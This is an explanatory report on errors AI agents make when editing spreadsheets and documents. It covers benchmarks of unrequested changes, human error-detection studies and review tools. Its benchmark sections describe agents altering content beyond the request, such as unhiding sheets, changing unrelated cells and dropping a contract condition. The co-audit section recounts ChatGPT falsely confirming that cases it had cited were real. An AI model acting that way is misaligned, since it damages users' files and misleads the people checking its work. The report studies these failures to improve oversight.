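*Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 211 sets of questions about government data and sorted one agent's wrong answers by type of error. For that agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.2% of the wrong answers came from errors in transforming the data. Common examples were misreading day-first dates and failing to convert strings such as "1,234,567" into numbers. The study gives no separate figure for dates.

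*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with the same questions on clean tables and on tables with planted faults. When some entries had inconsistent formats, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 100% to 79.2%, and that of GPT-4.1 from 98.1% to 73.6%, even though the instructions told the models to watch for such faults. The inconsistencies involved units and capital letters as well as dates. The figures are also rough because they come from only 53 tasks, and o3-mini did slightly better on the inconsistent tables than on the clean ones. All of these models are now old, so the results are little evidence of how often current agents make such errors.

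Even the answers used to score data cleaning can contain faulty conversions. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined Rayyan, a table of 1,000 medical articles that researchers use to test data cleaning. It has a "dirty" version and a supposedly correct one, in which the date 1/1/13 has become 1/13/01 and pages 70-6 have become Jun-70. When Yang and colleagues checked 44 of the dates against the medical database PubMed, the dirty version had the right year in 42 cases and the supposedly correct version in one. One cleaning program got credit for 461 repairs, of which 434 reproduced the faulty date conversion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got no credit for restoring a journal's identifier from Mar-22 to 0003-3022, which matched PubMed.

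### Checking an import

The best defence is to declare each column's type before loading the data. In Excel, this means opening the CSV file with an import tool instead of double-clicking it, so that the user can mark product codes as text and specify the date order. In pandas, the agent can load identifiers as strings and give the exact date format. Abeysooriya and colleagues prefer scripts to spreadsheets because Python and R don't turn gene names into dates. This is good advice for gene names, but a script can still lose leading zeros if it lets pandas infer the column types.

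Whoever creates the file can prevent the date problem by writing dates with the year first, as in 2026-03-04. Declaring a format helps less when a column mixes two formats. If the agent declares a day-first format, pandas will reject 03/20/2026 but read New York's 03/05/2026, which means 5 March, as 3 May. The agent has to convert each office's rows separately.

After the import, a few comparisons with the source will find most of the remaining errors. Here are the results for the seven orders:

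| Check | In the source | In Excel, with American settings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rows | 7 | 7 |
| Total of all orders | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| Cells that hold a real date | 7 | 6 |
| Latest date | 3 April | 3 May |
| March total | $1,800 | $1,500 |

The row count and the grand total both pass, because the conversion affected only the dates. Both are still worth checking, since the row count would reveal truncation and the grand total would reveal amounts stored as text. For identifiers, the agent can compare the number of different values, which would catch ten order numbers that became one, and their lengths, which would catch 00123 becoming 123. Ziemann and colleagues suggest copying a column of gene names to a new sheet and sorting it, which brings any dates to the top.

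Of these checks, only the March total shows how large the error is, but the source figure has to come from the two offices. If the CSV file had no office column, nobody could tell from it whether order 3 belonged to March or April, and the agent would have to ask.

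## Changes nobody asked for

An agent editing someone else's file can damage work that was already correct. A manager who asks for a new March figure will look at March when the file comes back, but probably won't check that August's price is still $10.

### The scope of an edit

The scope of an edit is the set of changes that the request requires or allows. Suppose the manager of the sales workbook writes, "March was 150 units, not 100." The request directly concerns one cell, B4, but other figures must change as a result. The formulas raise March's revenue to $1,500 and both the total and the Summary figure to $12,500. If somebody has typed "Revenue was $1,000 in every month" under the table, the agent has to rewrite that sentence too. The other months, the price, the formulas and any hidden sheets must stay as they were. The agent may also make a few optional changes, such as adding a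 note to say when the figure changed.

An agent can change too little or too much. In Wu and Wu's electricity task, the agent has to correct California's January total from 20,705,477 megawatt-hours to 20,075,477. If it corrects only the workbook, the slides still show a total that is 630,000 megawatt-hours too high. Correcting both but also rewriting the raw records goes too far, because those records are the evidence for the correction and nobody could reliably check it without them. Making all the files match isn't enough either, since they could all contain the same wrong number.

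Some unrequested changes are improvements, and how an agent should handle those is less obvious. Suppose the sum in D14 has always stopped at D12, so the managers have been seeing annual revenue of $11,000. While correcting March, the agent notices the error and extends the sum, which brings the total to the correct $12,500. The managers asked for a correction of 50 extra units at $10, worth $500, but they will see revenue rise by $1,500. If nobody tells them about the second correction, they may conclude that March was far better than it was. The agent should either leave the formula alone and point out the mistake, or fix it and say so. Reporting it first is usually safer, because a formula that looks wrong to a newcomer is sometimes deliberate.

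### What happened when agents edited office files

Wu and Wu's benchmark, OfficeEditBench, has 170 editing tasks in three tiers. Each of the 50 Easy tasks is a small change to one workbook, presentation or Word document. The 70 Medium tasks need more context, and some involve linked files. Each of the 50 Hard tasks involves all three kinds of file, with workbooks of 160,000 to 220,000 rows, over 100 slides and about 90 pages of text. The Hard tasks also include separate documents that show which changes somebody has approved.

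An output passes only if it meets every check for its task, including checks on the changes the agent had to make and on the content it had to leave alone. Wu and Wu also give partial scores out of 100. For an Easy task, 70 points are for the requested change, 10 for leaving the rest alone, 10 for keeping the file's structure and 10 for a file that opens. An agent that makes the right change but spoils an unrelated cell therefore scores 90 and fails.

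Here is how many tasks each of three products passed, as of late September 2026:

| Tier | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50 tasks) | 43 | 29 | 42 |
| Medium (70 tasks) | 37 | 35 | 44 |
| Hard (50 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubao's Easy result is lower almost entirely because of presentations. It passed 28 of the 30 workbook and Word tasks but only one of the 20 PowerPoint tasks. If a slide deck's structure doesn't match, the grader marks everything after that as failed, so some of the text on those slides may have been correct.

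Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 Easy tasks. It still failed eight of them, all workbooks, because a hidden sheet named Lists had become visible. WorkBuddy had the same average score as Codex on the 20 Easy workbooks, 96, but passed 19 of them, while Codex passed 12. Small changes like this are easy to miss in an average because each one lowers the score by only a few points.

On the Medium tasks, WorkBuddy made every required change in 45 outputs, but eight of those still failed because it also changed something it should have left alone. Codex made every required change in 49 outputs, and five of those failed for the same reason. The AVERAGE formula that turned into a constant comes from this tier. That output's numbers passed, but it failed the checks for editable formulas and for whether the result updates when the source data changes.

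Two other WorkBuddy outputs had errors in their text. In one, the user changed the rule for late flights so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counts as late. The agent updated the rule, but a paragraph and a table still described a flight that was 15 minutes late as on time. In the other, the agent changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as required, but dropped the condition that there must be a compliant invoice. A reader could not tell this from the new sentence alone. If the deadline was for payment, as seems likely, the document would now commit the buyer to pay within 30 days of acceptance even if the supplier had never sent a proper invoice.

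The zeros on the Hard tasks are the most striking result, since the products nearly always delivered files that opened (46, 50 and 49 sets out of 50). On average, the outputs earned only 35% to 44% of the points for required changes, and none earned them all, so the zeros aren't mainly due to the harsh rule that fails an output for one missed check out of several dozen. The outputs also changed things they shouldn't have. Of the 49 sets of files that Codex delivered, all failed the check on the rest of the Word document, and 35 failed the check on the rest of the workbook.

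Nobody has compared the automatic verdicts with human judgements, so it is unknown how many of these outputs a person would reject. Wu and Wu did test the grader on the Easy tasks. It accepted all 50 of their own solutions and rejected all 50 files in which they had made the right change and then altered something unrelated. This shows that the grader can catch a planted change, but the test didn't measure how often it rejects acceptable work.

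The grader certainly rejects some correct work. In one Medium task, Codex put the exact January electricity figure, 20.075477 million megawatt-hours, in a chart. The reference solution had rounded it to 20.0755 million, and the grader failed Codex over the difference of 23 megawatt-hours. In another task, Codex's notes gave the correct figures and said that they excluded four cancelled flights, but the grader required a particular Chinese phrase. Five of WorkBuddy's Word documents may have failed only because the software had renumbered the internal labels for styles, which readers don't see.

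Wu and Wu acknowledge several other limits. They didn't give the products matching time or budgets, some results come from a second or third attempt, and they can't rule out that an agent had access to the published solutions. They wrote the requests themselves, and the 50 Hard tasks reuse only four sets of source files. The results are therefore a poor basis for ranking the three products. The finding that sheets were unhidden is among the firmer ones, because Wu and Wu opened those eight workbooks and confirmed the change.

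### Does an unhidden sheet matter?

A sheet named Lists probably holds the options for drop-down menus, and unhiding it doesn't change any figures. Wu and Wu don't claim that doing so makes the workbook unusable. But people also hide content because they don't want it to count, as a case from 2008 shows.

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Barclays agreed to buy some of its business. Barclays' law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, had to give the bankruptcy court a list of the contracts in the deal. According to Computerworld's *Excel error gives Barclays too much Lehman*, the firm received the spreadsheet, which had almost 1,000 rows, at 7:48 pm on 18 September. It had to be on the court's website as a PDF before midnight. Computerworld reports that Barclays sent the file, but the ABA Journal reports that it came from a Lehman representative.

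A first-year lawyer got the job of making the list readable. *Hidden spreadsheet rows hit Barclays with toxic Lehman contracts* (Stokdyk, 2008) quotes the lawyer's statement to the court. Some rows were too close together or too far apart, so the lawyer "globally re-sized all the rows" and removed several columns. The lawyer didn't know that the file had hidden rows. These held 179 contracts marked "N", meaning that Barclays was not taking them. Resizing the rows made these contracts visible, but the "N" marks did not appear in the new version.

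The firm sent the PDF to the court at 11:37 pm. The sale closed on 22 September with the extra contracts on the list, and nobody noticed until 1 October, according to the first report of the mistake, Above the Law's *The Case For Sleep* (2008). Finextra's *Excel error leaves Barclays with unwanted Lehman assets* reports that Barclays then posted a corrected list and notified the other parties, and that the firm asked the court to confirm that the 179 contracts weren't part of the deal.

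The lawyer did more or less what a colleague had asked, and every contract name and number in the PDF could have been correct. But the colleague had asked only for a change to the list's appearance, and the edit changed which contracts were on it. Unhiding a sheet could do similar harm if the sheet held rejected bids or old prices and somebody printed the whole workbook, or if it held salaries and somebody emailed the workbook to a client. An agent usually can't tell why a sheet is hidden, so it should leave it hidden unless the user says otherwise.

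### Damage that builds up over many edits

People often ask for a long series of changes to the same file, and small losses from each could add up. Measuring this is hard because someone would normally have to write the correct version of the document after every edit. Laban and colleagues avoided this step in DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation.

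One test pairs each edit with its inverse. In one example, a model has to split a non-profit organisation's accounts from a single file into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it has to merge those files back into one, in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so the original serves as the answer key. Ten such round trips in a row make 20 edits.

A program written for each field compares the final document with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Laban and colleagues used real documents of up to about 5,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word) and added some related documents that the model didn't need.

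They tested 19 models. The table shows the three best and one older model. A "critical failure" is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |

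The three best models lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Losses varied widely by field. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the content after 20 edits, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 11 of the 52 fields. Earnings statements were among the harder documents. Losses were also greater in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000.

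Most round trips did almost no damage and a few did a great deal, though the averages make the damage look gradual. Critical failures accounted for at least 80% of every model's total loss, and half of the runs with Opus 4.6 had none. A user who carefully checks the first few edits and finds no errors therefore has less reason than it seems to trust the next one. Edits that reorganised the whole document, such as splitting and merging, were much riskier than local changes to the text.

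Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly corrupted it. Laban and colleagues counted the items in each document before and after a round trip. They treated missing items as deletion and attributed the rest of the loss to corruption, meaning that the item was still there but wrong. Counting the rows would reveal a deletion, but not an amount that changed from $410 to $140.

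### How far the 25% applies to office work

DELEGATE-52 uses only plain text formats, and in the main experiment the models had no tools. To change one line, a model had to write out the whole document again, and it could introduce an error in any line. An agent that uses a short program to change B4 in a workbook never rewrites the other cells. The 25% figure is therefore probably too high for simple edits to a workbook, although such programs can cause other errors, such as overwriting formulas with old results.

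Laban and colleagues tested part of this objection by giving four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by about 6 points on average after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. With the tools, the models read two to five times as much text, and they often rewrote the whole file instead of editing it with code. The researchers also left out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. They describe their harness as basic, so the result doesn't rule out that a better one would help.

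The round trips are artificial too. Real users don't split a set of accounts by category and merge it again ten times, and they would probably notice a serious loss and go back to an earlier version. But the method can also miss errors. Suppose a model has to convert a $10 price to euros at 0.90 and then back. If it mistakenly uses 0.80 both times, the price becomes €8 instead of €9 and then returns to $10, for a perfect score. Anyone who used the euro version would have the wrong price. A model could also score well by not attempting the edits, though Laban and colleagues checked that the models did.

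The newest model tested dates from March 2026. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months before that, so current models would probably score higher. But a higher score may mean only that critical failures come later. In the tests, better models went longer before their first critical failure, and the documents were still losing content after 100 edits.

Tests with real Word files are a better guide to ordinary editing. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave six coding agents 280 documents in which one item, such as a heading, table or picture, had lost its formatting, and asked them to restore it. Each document came with three versions of the instruction: one listed every change, one pointed to a similar item to copy, and one left the agent to work out the right format. The grader scored the item and, separately, whether anything else in the document had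 changed.

| Agent | Item correct | Rest of the document unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 60.2% | 90.6% |
| Claude Code with GLM 5.2 | 36.0% | 90.2% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Kimi CLI with Kimi K2.6 | 31.5% | 85.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 41.5% | 62.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 55.7% |

Each task concerned a single item, but even the best agent changed something else in nearly one document in ten. Common problems were altered text, formatting that spread to other items, and changes to the structure of other items. An agent's skill at its assigned task doesn't predict how much else it will change. GLM 5.2 got the item right much less often than Opus 4.6 but left the rest of the document alone equally often.

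The way an agent edits the file may explain some of the damage. A Word document is a compressed folder of text files, and some agents unpacked it, edited those files directly and repacked it. Word sometimes couldn't open the result or silently dropped the change. The scores are calculated over all 280 documents, so a file that wouldn't open probably counts as changed.

These figures seem to conflict with DELEGATE-52, where GPT-5.4 kept 94% of the content after two edits, mostly because the scoring differs. An agent that spoils one paragraph in a hundred keeps 99% of the content but fails a test that allows no changes. The strict test is better for a contract, where one altered paragraph can matter more than the other 99.

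Opus 4.6's 9.4% chance of changing something it wasn't asked to change would compound to about a 63% chance of at least one such change over ten independent edits. The real figure may be lower, because DELEGATE-52 found that damage clusters in certain runs.

### Comparing the file before and after

The most direct way to find unrequested changes is to keep a copy of the original and list every difference between it and the edited version. A script that compares the right things can do this in seconds.

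Suppose an agent corrects the March entry in B4 of the sales workbook but also changes August's price, in C9, from $10 to $9 and unhides a sheet. The Summary figure is now $12,400 instead of $12,500. A comparison of results lists six cells: B4, C9, the revenues for March and August, the total and the Summary figure. A comparison of cell contents (typed entries and formulas) lists only B4 and C9, because the formulas haven't changed. The manager, who asked for one change, can see at once that the agent edited two cells.

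Each kind of comparison finds different faults:

| Change to the file | Results | Entries and formulas | Sheet settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March's units corrected, as requested | Differ | Differ | Same |
| August's price changed | Differ | Differ | Same |
| Total typed in as 12500 | Same as in a correct file | Differ | Same |
| Hidden sheet made visible | Same | Same | Differ |

Comparing pictures of the pages is much less reliable. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 images of each document from before and after its formatting changed, and a list of 81 properties that might differ. About three quarters of the changes it reported were real, but it found only 35% of the actual changes. It usually detected changes in colour and bold type but often missed changes in font or line spacing. A person comparing two printouts might do no better.

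An overly literal comparison produces false alarms, such as flagging the renumbered styles in Wu and Wu's tests. Ding and colleagues avoided some of these by having Word open both files and report the formatting it would apply. A paragraph made bold by its style then matches one made bold by hand. For workbooks, recalculating both copies before comparing them helps, since a program may have left old results in one of them.

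Inserted rows cause a different kind of false alarm. If the agent adds a row for a trade fair above June, a comparison by cell address flags every row from June to the total as changed. The script has to match rows by month instead, and treat =B7*C7 in row 7 and =B8*C8 in row 8 as the same formula.

### When hundreds of cells are supposed to change

A list of differences gets harder to check as it gets longer. The tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* changed about 594 cells on average, and few people will read that many lines carefully.

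A user asks an agent to raise the prices of all 600 products in a catalogue by 10%. The agent raises 599 of them and misses one, which stays at $25. One of the raised prices goes from $40 to $41 instead of $44. The agent also raises the delivery charge from $5 to $5.50, which nobody asked for. The comparison finds exactly 600 differences, the number the user expected, although three cells are wrong. It doesn't list the missed price, because that price didn't change.

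The solution is to write down the scope before looking at the differences and then test the file against it:

1. Every price in the new file should be 1.1 times the price in the old one. This finds the $25 and the $41.
2. Every entry and formula outside the price column should be the same as before. This finds the delivery charge.

Nobody has to read the 598 correct changes. The second test would find the delivery charge even though it also rose by exactly 10%.

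This works only if the change follows a rule. If the agent replaces hundreds of figures with restated ones from a new set of accounts, a comparison with the old file can confirm that it changed the right cells, but not that it entered the right numbers. Somebody has to check those against the accounts. The comparison also won't reveal the error if the agent and the reviewer have both misread the request, for example if the 10% was meant to apply to the profit margin.

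Prose is even harder to check, because an unrequested change can be in the same sentence the user wanted to change. In the document with the new deadline, a comparison would mark the altered sentence. The reviewer expects a change there, sees "30 days" and moves on without noticing that the invoice condition is gone. The comparison has to show the deleted words next to the new ones, and the reviewer has to read both.

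A comparison also can't show places that should have changed but didn't, such as the table that still listed the late flight as on time. Searching every file for the old value will find some of them. After the electricity correction, for example, no chart or conclusion should still contain 20,705,477. The search should also cover rounded versions, because a slide may still show 20.7 million when the correct figure rounds to 20.1 million.

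## How many errors people find when they check

Comparing files reduces how much a reviewer has to read, but somebody still has to notice the errors. Panko reviewed nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, in which people who searched a spreadsheet for errors found about 60% of them on average. People are much better at avoiding errors, and fill in 95% to 99% of cells correctly.

### Planting errors and counting the misses

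To calculate a detection rate, researchers have to know how many errors a workbook contains, so they usually add the errors themselves to a correct workbook. They then give it to people who don't know where the errors are. Someone who finds six of ten added errors has a detection rate of 60%.

Programmers have also used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain, a method that Mills developed in 1972. Suppose one person plants ten errors in a workbook, and a colleague finds six of them along with nine real errors. If the colleague is equally good at finding both kinds, the nine are 60% of the real errors, so the workbook had 15 real errors and six are still to be found.

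An estimate based on planted errors will be badly wrong if they are easier to find than real ones. If a colleague finds nine real errors, and that is only 30% of them, there were 30 and 21 remain. Aurigemma and Panko explain in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that people tend to plant errors that are simple to define, and overlook some kinds that occur naturally. A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and plant errors that are harder to find than real ones.

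Aurigemma and Panko avoided the problem by using natural errors. They took 44 workbooks, containing 97 errors, that students had built for the slow-cooker problem, and had other students search one workbook each. These students found 54 errors (56%), which is close to the usual rate for planted ones. They found 69% of the errors in carrying out a plan but only 48% of the errors in the plan itself. The similarity to the rate for planted errors is reassuring, but students both built and checked these workbooks, and a company's workbooks may be harder to check.

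### Which errors people miss

Most of the other experiments used planted errors. Galletta and colleagues ran an early one in 1993, which *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises. Anderson tested 65 people for a master's thesis in 2004. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) compared students with professionals and counted an error as found only if the participant corrected it.

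| Experiment | Who searched | Errors | Share found or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues, 1993 | Accountants and MBA students | Planted | 56% |
| Panko, 1999 | Students working alone | Planted | 63% |
| Anderson, 2004 | 65 spreadsheet users | 15 planted | 37% |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 34 students | 42 planted | 58% |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 13 professionals | 42 planted | 72% |
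| Aurigemma and Panko, 2010 | Students | 97 natural | 56% |

Anderson's participants had used spreadsheets for almost seven years on average, so inexperience doesn't explain their low score. They probably scored low because some of the errors were hard to find. Nobody found every error. About half the participants (52%) found a formula with an incomplete range, like the sales total that stops at D12, but only 15% found a number stored as text, and 2% found a problem with the year 2000.

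Panko gives rough detection rates by type of error: 85% to 99% for slips and lapses, 40% to 60% for errors in formulas, and close to zero for errors in the design of the model, including omissions. Anderson's results don't fit this pattern well. Only 32% of his participants found a typing error in the data, while 58% found a formula that left out a variable, the highest rate for any error in his study.

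The second error may have been easier to notice because it was an omission inside a formula. Someone who reads a profit formula has a good chance of noticing that it leaves out costs, but when a row for refunds is missing, there is no formula to read.

Detection rates are similar in other kinds of checking. Panko reports that proofreaders find 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. He says a programmer inspecting code alone finds 20% to 40% of errors, although he gave 40% to 60% in his earlier paper. Software companies therefore inspect code in teams, which usually find 60% to 80% of errors.

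In these experiments, people searched the spreadsheet for errors. In practice, many people only check whether the results look reasonable. Panko calls this a "whiskey cure", after the popular but useless remedy for a cold. If people find an error this way, they feel they are good at finding errors. Otherwise, they conclude that the workbook is correct. Panko still recommends this check because it takes almost no effort, but he says people should not rely on it alone.

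### Experience, instructions and time

It is unclear how much experience helps. In the 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, qualified accountants found slightly more errors than MBA students, but experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones, though they finished sooner. But Bishop and McDaid found that professionals corrected 79% of the formula errors and students 63%, and the professionals were also faster. They suggest that the earlier study may have missed the difference because its participants rated their own experience. However, their own sample had only 13 professionals, who had no time limit, while the students had an hour in class.

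The professionals corrected one formula less often than the students did, 38% of the time compared with 58%. The formula was supposed to give a warning when expenses went above 70,000, but a planted error had changed the limit to 7,000. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell twice, and even those who corrected it spent only about 14 seconds on it the first time. Bishop and McDaid suspect that the professionals understood the formula so easily that they didn't read the number carefully.

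People who find an error don't always fix it correctly. Another formula pointed to the wrong cell on a different sheet, and 38% of the professionals corrected it, while 46% noticed the error but replaced it with another mistake.

Telling people what to look for seems to help. Howe and Simkin told 228 students that a workbook might contain spelling and other clerical errors, and the students found 66% of the clerical errors. Bishop and McDaid later used a nearly identical workbook in their experiment. Their participants showed little interest in clerical errors, and the students corrected 11% of them and the professionals 17%. A reviewer who knows that agents sometimes paste values over formulas will presumably find more pasted values than one asked only to "check the model".

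Careful checking is also slow. Panko's students took about 45 minutes to inspect a workbook with roughly 20 distinct formulas, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008). At that speed, a model with 400 distinct formulas would take 15 hours. Panko reports that software inspectors find far fewer errors after about an hour, so the reviewer would have to spread the work over many sessions.

People who hurry tend to skip cells. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells each participant selected, and the number of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors people corrected. This doesn't prove that inspecting more cells finds more errors, since careful people may do both, but people are unlikely to find an error in a formula they haven't looked at.

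Printing the workbook may help too. In a 1997 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, people who searched a paper copy found more errors than people who searched on a screen. This is weak evidence for printing a large model today, because screens have improved a lot since then and a printout makes it harder to trace a formula's references.

### Ten errors and more than one reviewer

Let *d* be the detection rate, *k* the number of reviewers and *m* the number of errors. One reviewer misses any given error with probability 1 − *d*. If the reviewers' misses are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *d*)^*k*. The average number of errors left is then:

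*m* × (1 − *d*)^*k*

The chance that the reviewers find every error between them is:

(1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*)^*m*

If a file contains ten errors and each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding any given one, one reviewer misses four on average and finds all ten 0.6% of the time. Two reviewers together miss an average of 1.6 and find all ten 17% of the time.

Real reviewers do worse than this because they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that five of the ten errors are easy, so that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding them, and the other five are hard, with a 30% chance. The average is still 60%, but a second reviewer now helps much less:

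| Reviewers | Errors left, all equally hard | Chance of finding all ten | Errors left, five easy and five hard | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.6% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 17% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 52% | 1.7 | 12% |

The second reviewer spends much of their time finding easy errors that the first has already found. Even three reviewers miss more than one error on average, and the errors they miss are nearly always hard to find.

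Three people checking a spreadsheet find more errors than one, but fewer than they would if their misses were independent. Panko's students found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups of three, whereas three independent reviewers would have found 95%. Bishop and McDaid combined their students' results into every possible group of three. These groups found 81% of the errors on average, compared with 93% if the misses had been independent. In a spreadsheet with ten errors, such a group would miss about two instead of fewer than one.

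In Panko's experiment, groups did better than individuals only because they pooled the errors their members had already found alone. Reviewers could therefore get most of the benefit by working separately and combining their lists. They may still need to meet to decide which items are real errors.

Two separate lists also help to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose each reviewer finds six errors and four of them are the same. The second reviewer found four of the first one's six, so they probably found about two thirds of all the errors. If their six errors are two thirds of the total, the total is nine. The reviewers have found eight between them, so about one remains. But this estimate also assumes that the reviewers find errors independently. In the example with five easy and five hard errors, the two lists would share 4.5 errors on average, which gives an estimate of eight errors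 when there are actually ten.

Adding AI reviewers has a similar limit. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems check the papers. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He didn't measure false alarms, so somebody using all the systems might have to read many wrong reports to find the 93 errors.

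### Checking work that an agent did

No published experiment seems to have measured what share of the errors in an agent's workbook people find. The 60% figure comes from workbooks that people built or that researchers deliberately added errors to, and there are reasons to expect a different rate for workbooks built by agents.

Misreadings and poor judgement caused most of the failures of the stronger agents that Poeltl and colleagues tested. These are errors in the plan, and Aurigemma and Panko's students found only 48% of such errors. That figure may therefore be a better guide than 60% to the share of agents' errors that people will find.

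An agent can also produce in minutes a model that takes days to inspect properly, and people tend to trust the model because it usually looks tidy. Thorne and Collins add that people who write their own formulas come to understand the workbook, that informal checking relies on this understanding, and that people who use AI may never gain it. For example, somebody who received the sales workbook from an agent instead of building it may not remember that there were refunds.

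People may also trust the agent because it is a machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it. Researchers who study language models more often use the broader term overreliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately.

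People find it hard to recognise their own omissions, and Panko's students were far too confident in workbooks they had built themselves. But someone checking an agent's work has no pride in it and may be suspicious from the start.

But most participants in the detection experiments were also checking workbooks they hadn't built, and they still found only about 60% of the errors. They knew to look for errors, whereas an office worker who asks an agent for a forecast mainly wants the forecast, so people probably find a smaller share of errors in ordinary use.

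The closest recent evidence comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Many missed the silent defects but were highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and some saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. Changing March's units in the sales workbook is this kind of check, because it can't reveal that the total leaves out December.

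Reviewers can also be too suspicious. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people judge AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. They were more likely to judge correctly when there was an error, which means they often rejected work that was fine. A high detection rate is less impressive if the reviewer also reports many correct cells as faulty, so experiments should measure both detection and false alarms.

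### The Deloitte report

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report that it had commissioned from Deloitte for A$440,000. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught these errors before publication, whatever checks they made.

Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the first one he noticed was a book attributed to a professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He went on to find up to 20 errors and told the media. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI system, and agreed to refund part of its fee.

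Rudge found the first error because he happened to know the professor's work. Reviewers without that knowledge could have found it by looking up every reference, which is tedious but needs no expertise. Most people would not have caught it by reading the report for plausibility, because a real professor's name next to a scholarly title looks normal. A detection rate can't be calculated from this case because nobody outside Deloitte knows how many errors its reviewers removed before delivery.

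### Tools that help people check

Researchers at Microsoft use the word co-audit for checking AI-generated work with the help of a tool. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes two such tools for spreadsheets.

One tool translates the AI's code into simple English. If a user asks for "average monthly sales", the tool might show that the AI divided the sales column by 12. A user whose table covers only nine months can see the error without reading code.

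The other tool, ColDeco, adds a column for each step of a complicated calculation and groups rows that the calculation treats the same way. In one example, the AI has to make initials from people's first, middle and last names. ColDeco puts the rows that wrongly give no result in their own group, so the user can look at one of them instead of scrolling through the whole table.

Gordon and colleagues also warn against asking a model to check itself. In their example, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real. The answer was yes, and a judge later fined him. The researchers don't measure how many more errors people find with their tools.

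Newer experiments have tested people working with spreadsheet agents. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 16 people used an agent called Pista, which pauses after each important step, shows the formula and explains what it did. They also used a version that made all its changes at once. With Pista, they detected an average of 2.12 issues per session, compared with 1.75 with the other version, and gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done. They completed about half of the subtasks successfully with both versions.

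The difference in issues detected is small for a study of 16 people. The researchers also counted only the issues that were found, so the results don't show what share of the errors people missed. Participants said Pista helped them notice things they would otherwise have missed. This is plausible, since a wrong formula is easier to see when it is shown alone, but people are poor judges of how many errors they miss.

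Users can also check an agent's plan before it builds anything, which should be a good time to catch a misreading of the request. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, had 24 people make or analyse workbooks with an agent that first asked questions and then proposed a plan. They answered 88 of its 99 questions, but only ten people changed the first plan. The other 14 may have received good plans. The finished workbooks differed little in content from those made without planning, but the researchers didn't test whether the formulas were correct.

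These results suggest that people are more willing to answer a specific question than to search a document for errors. An agent that asks "Should revenue be net of refunds?" may therefore prevent an omission that a reviewer would have missed, although nobody has tested this by planting errors.

Gordon and colleagues warn that people may also rely too much on a checking tool, particularly if they don't know which errors it can find. One Pista user said that trusting it more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

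## Software that searches a workbook for errors

A program can read every formula in a large workbook within seconds, but it usually has no correct answers to compare the results with. The sales workbook, for example, doesn't include the correct annual revenue of $12,000, so the program has to look for indirect signs of an error, such as a formula that differs from its neighbours. Programmers call this static analysis, because it examines the formulas and layout without checking the results.

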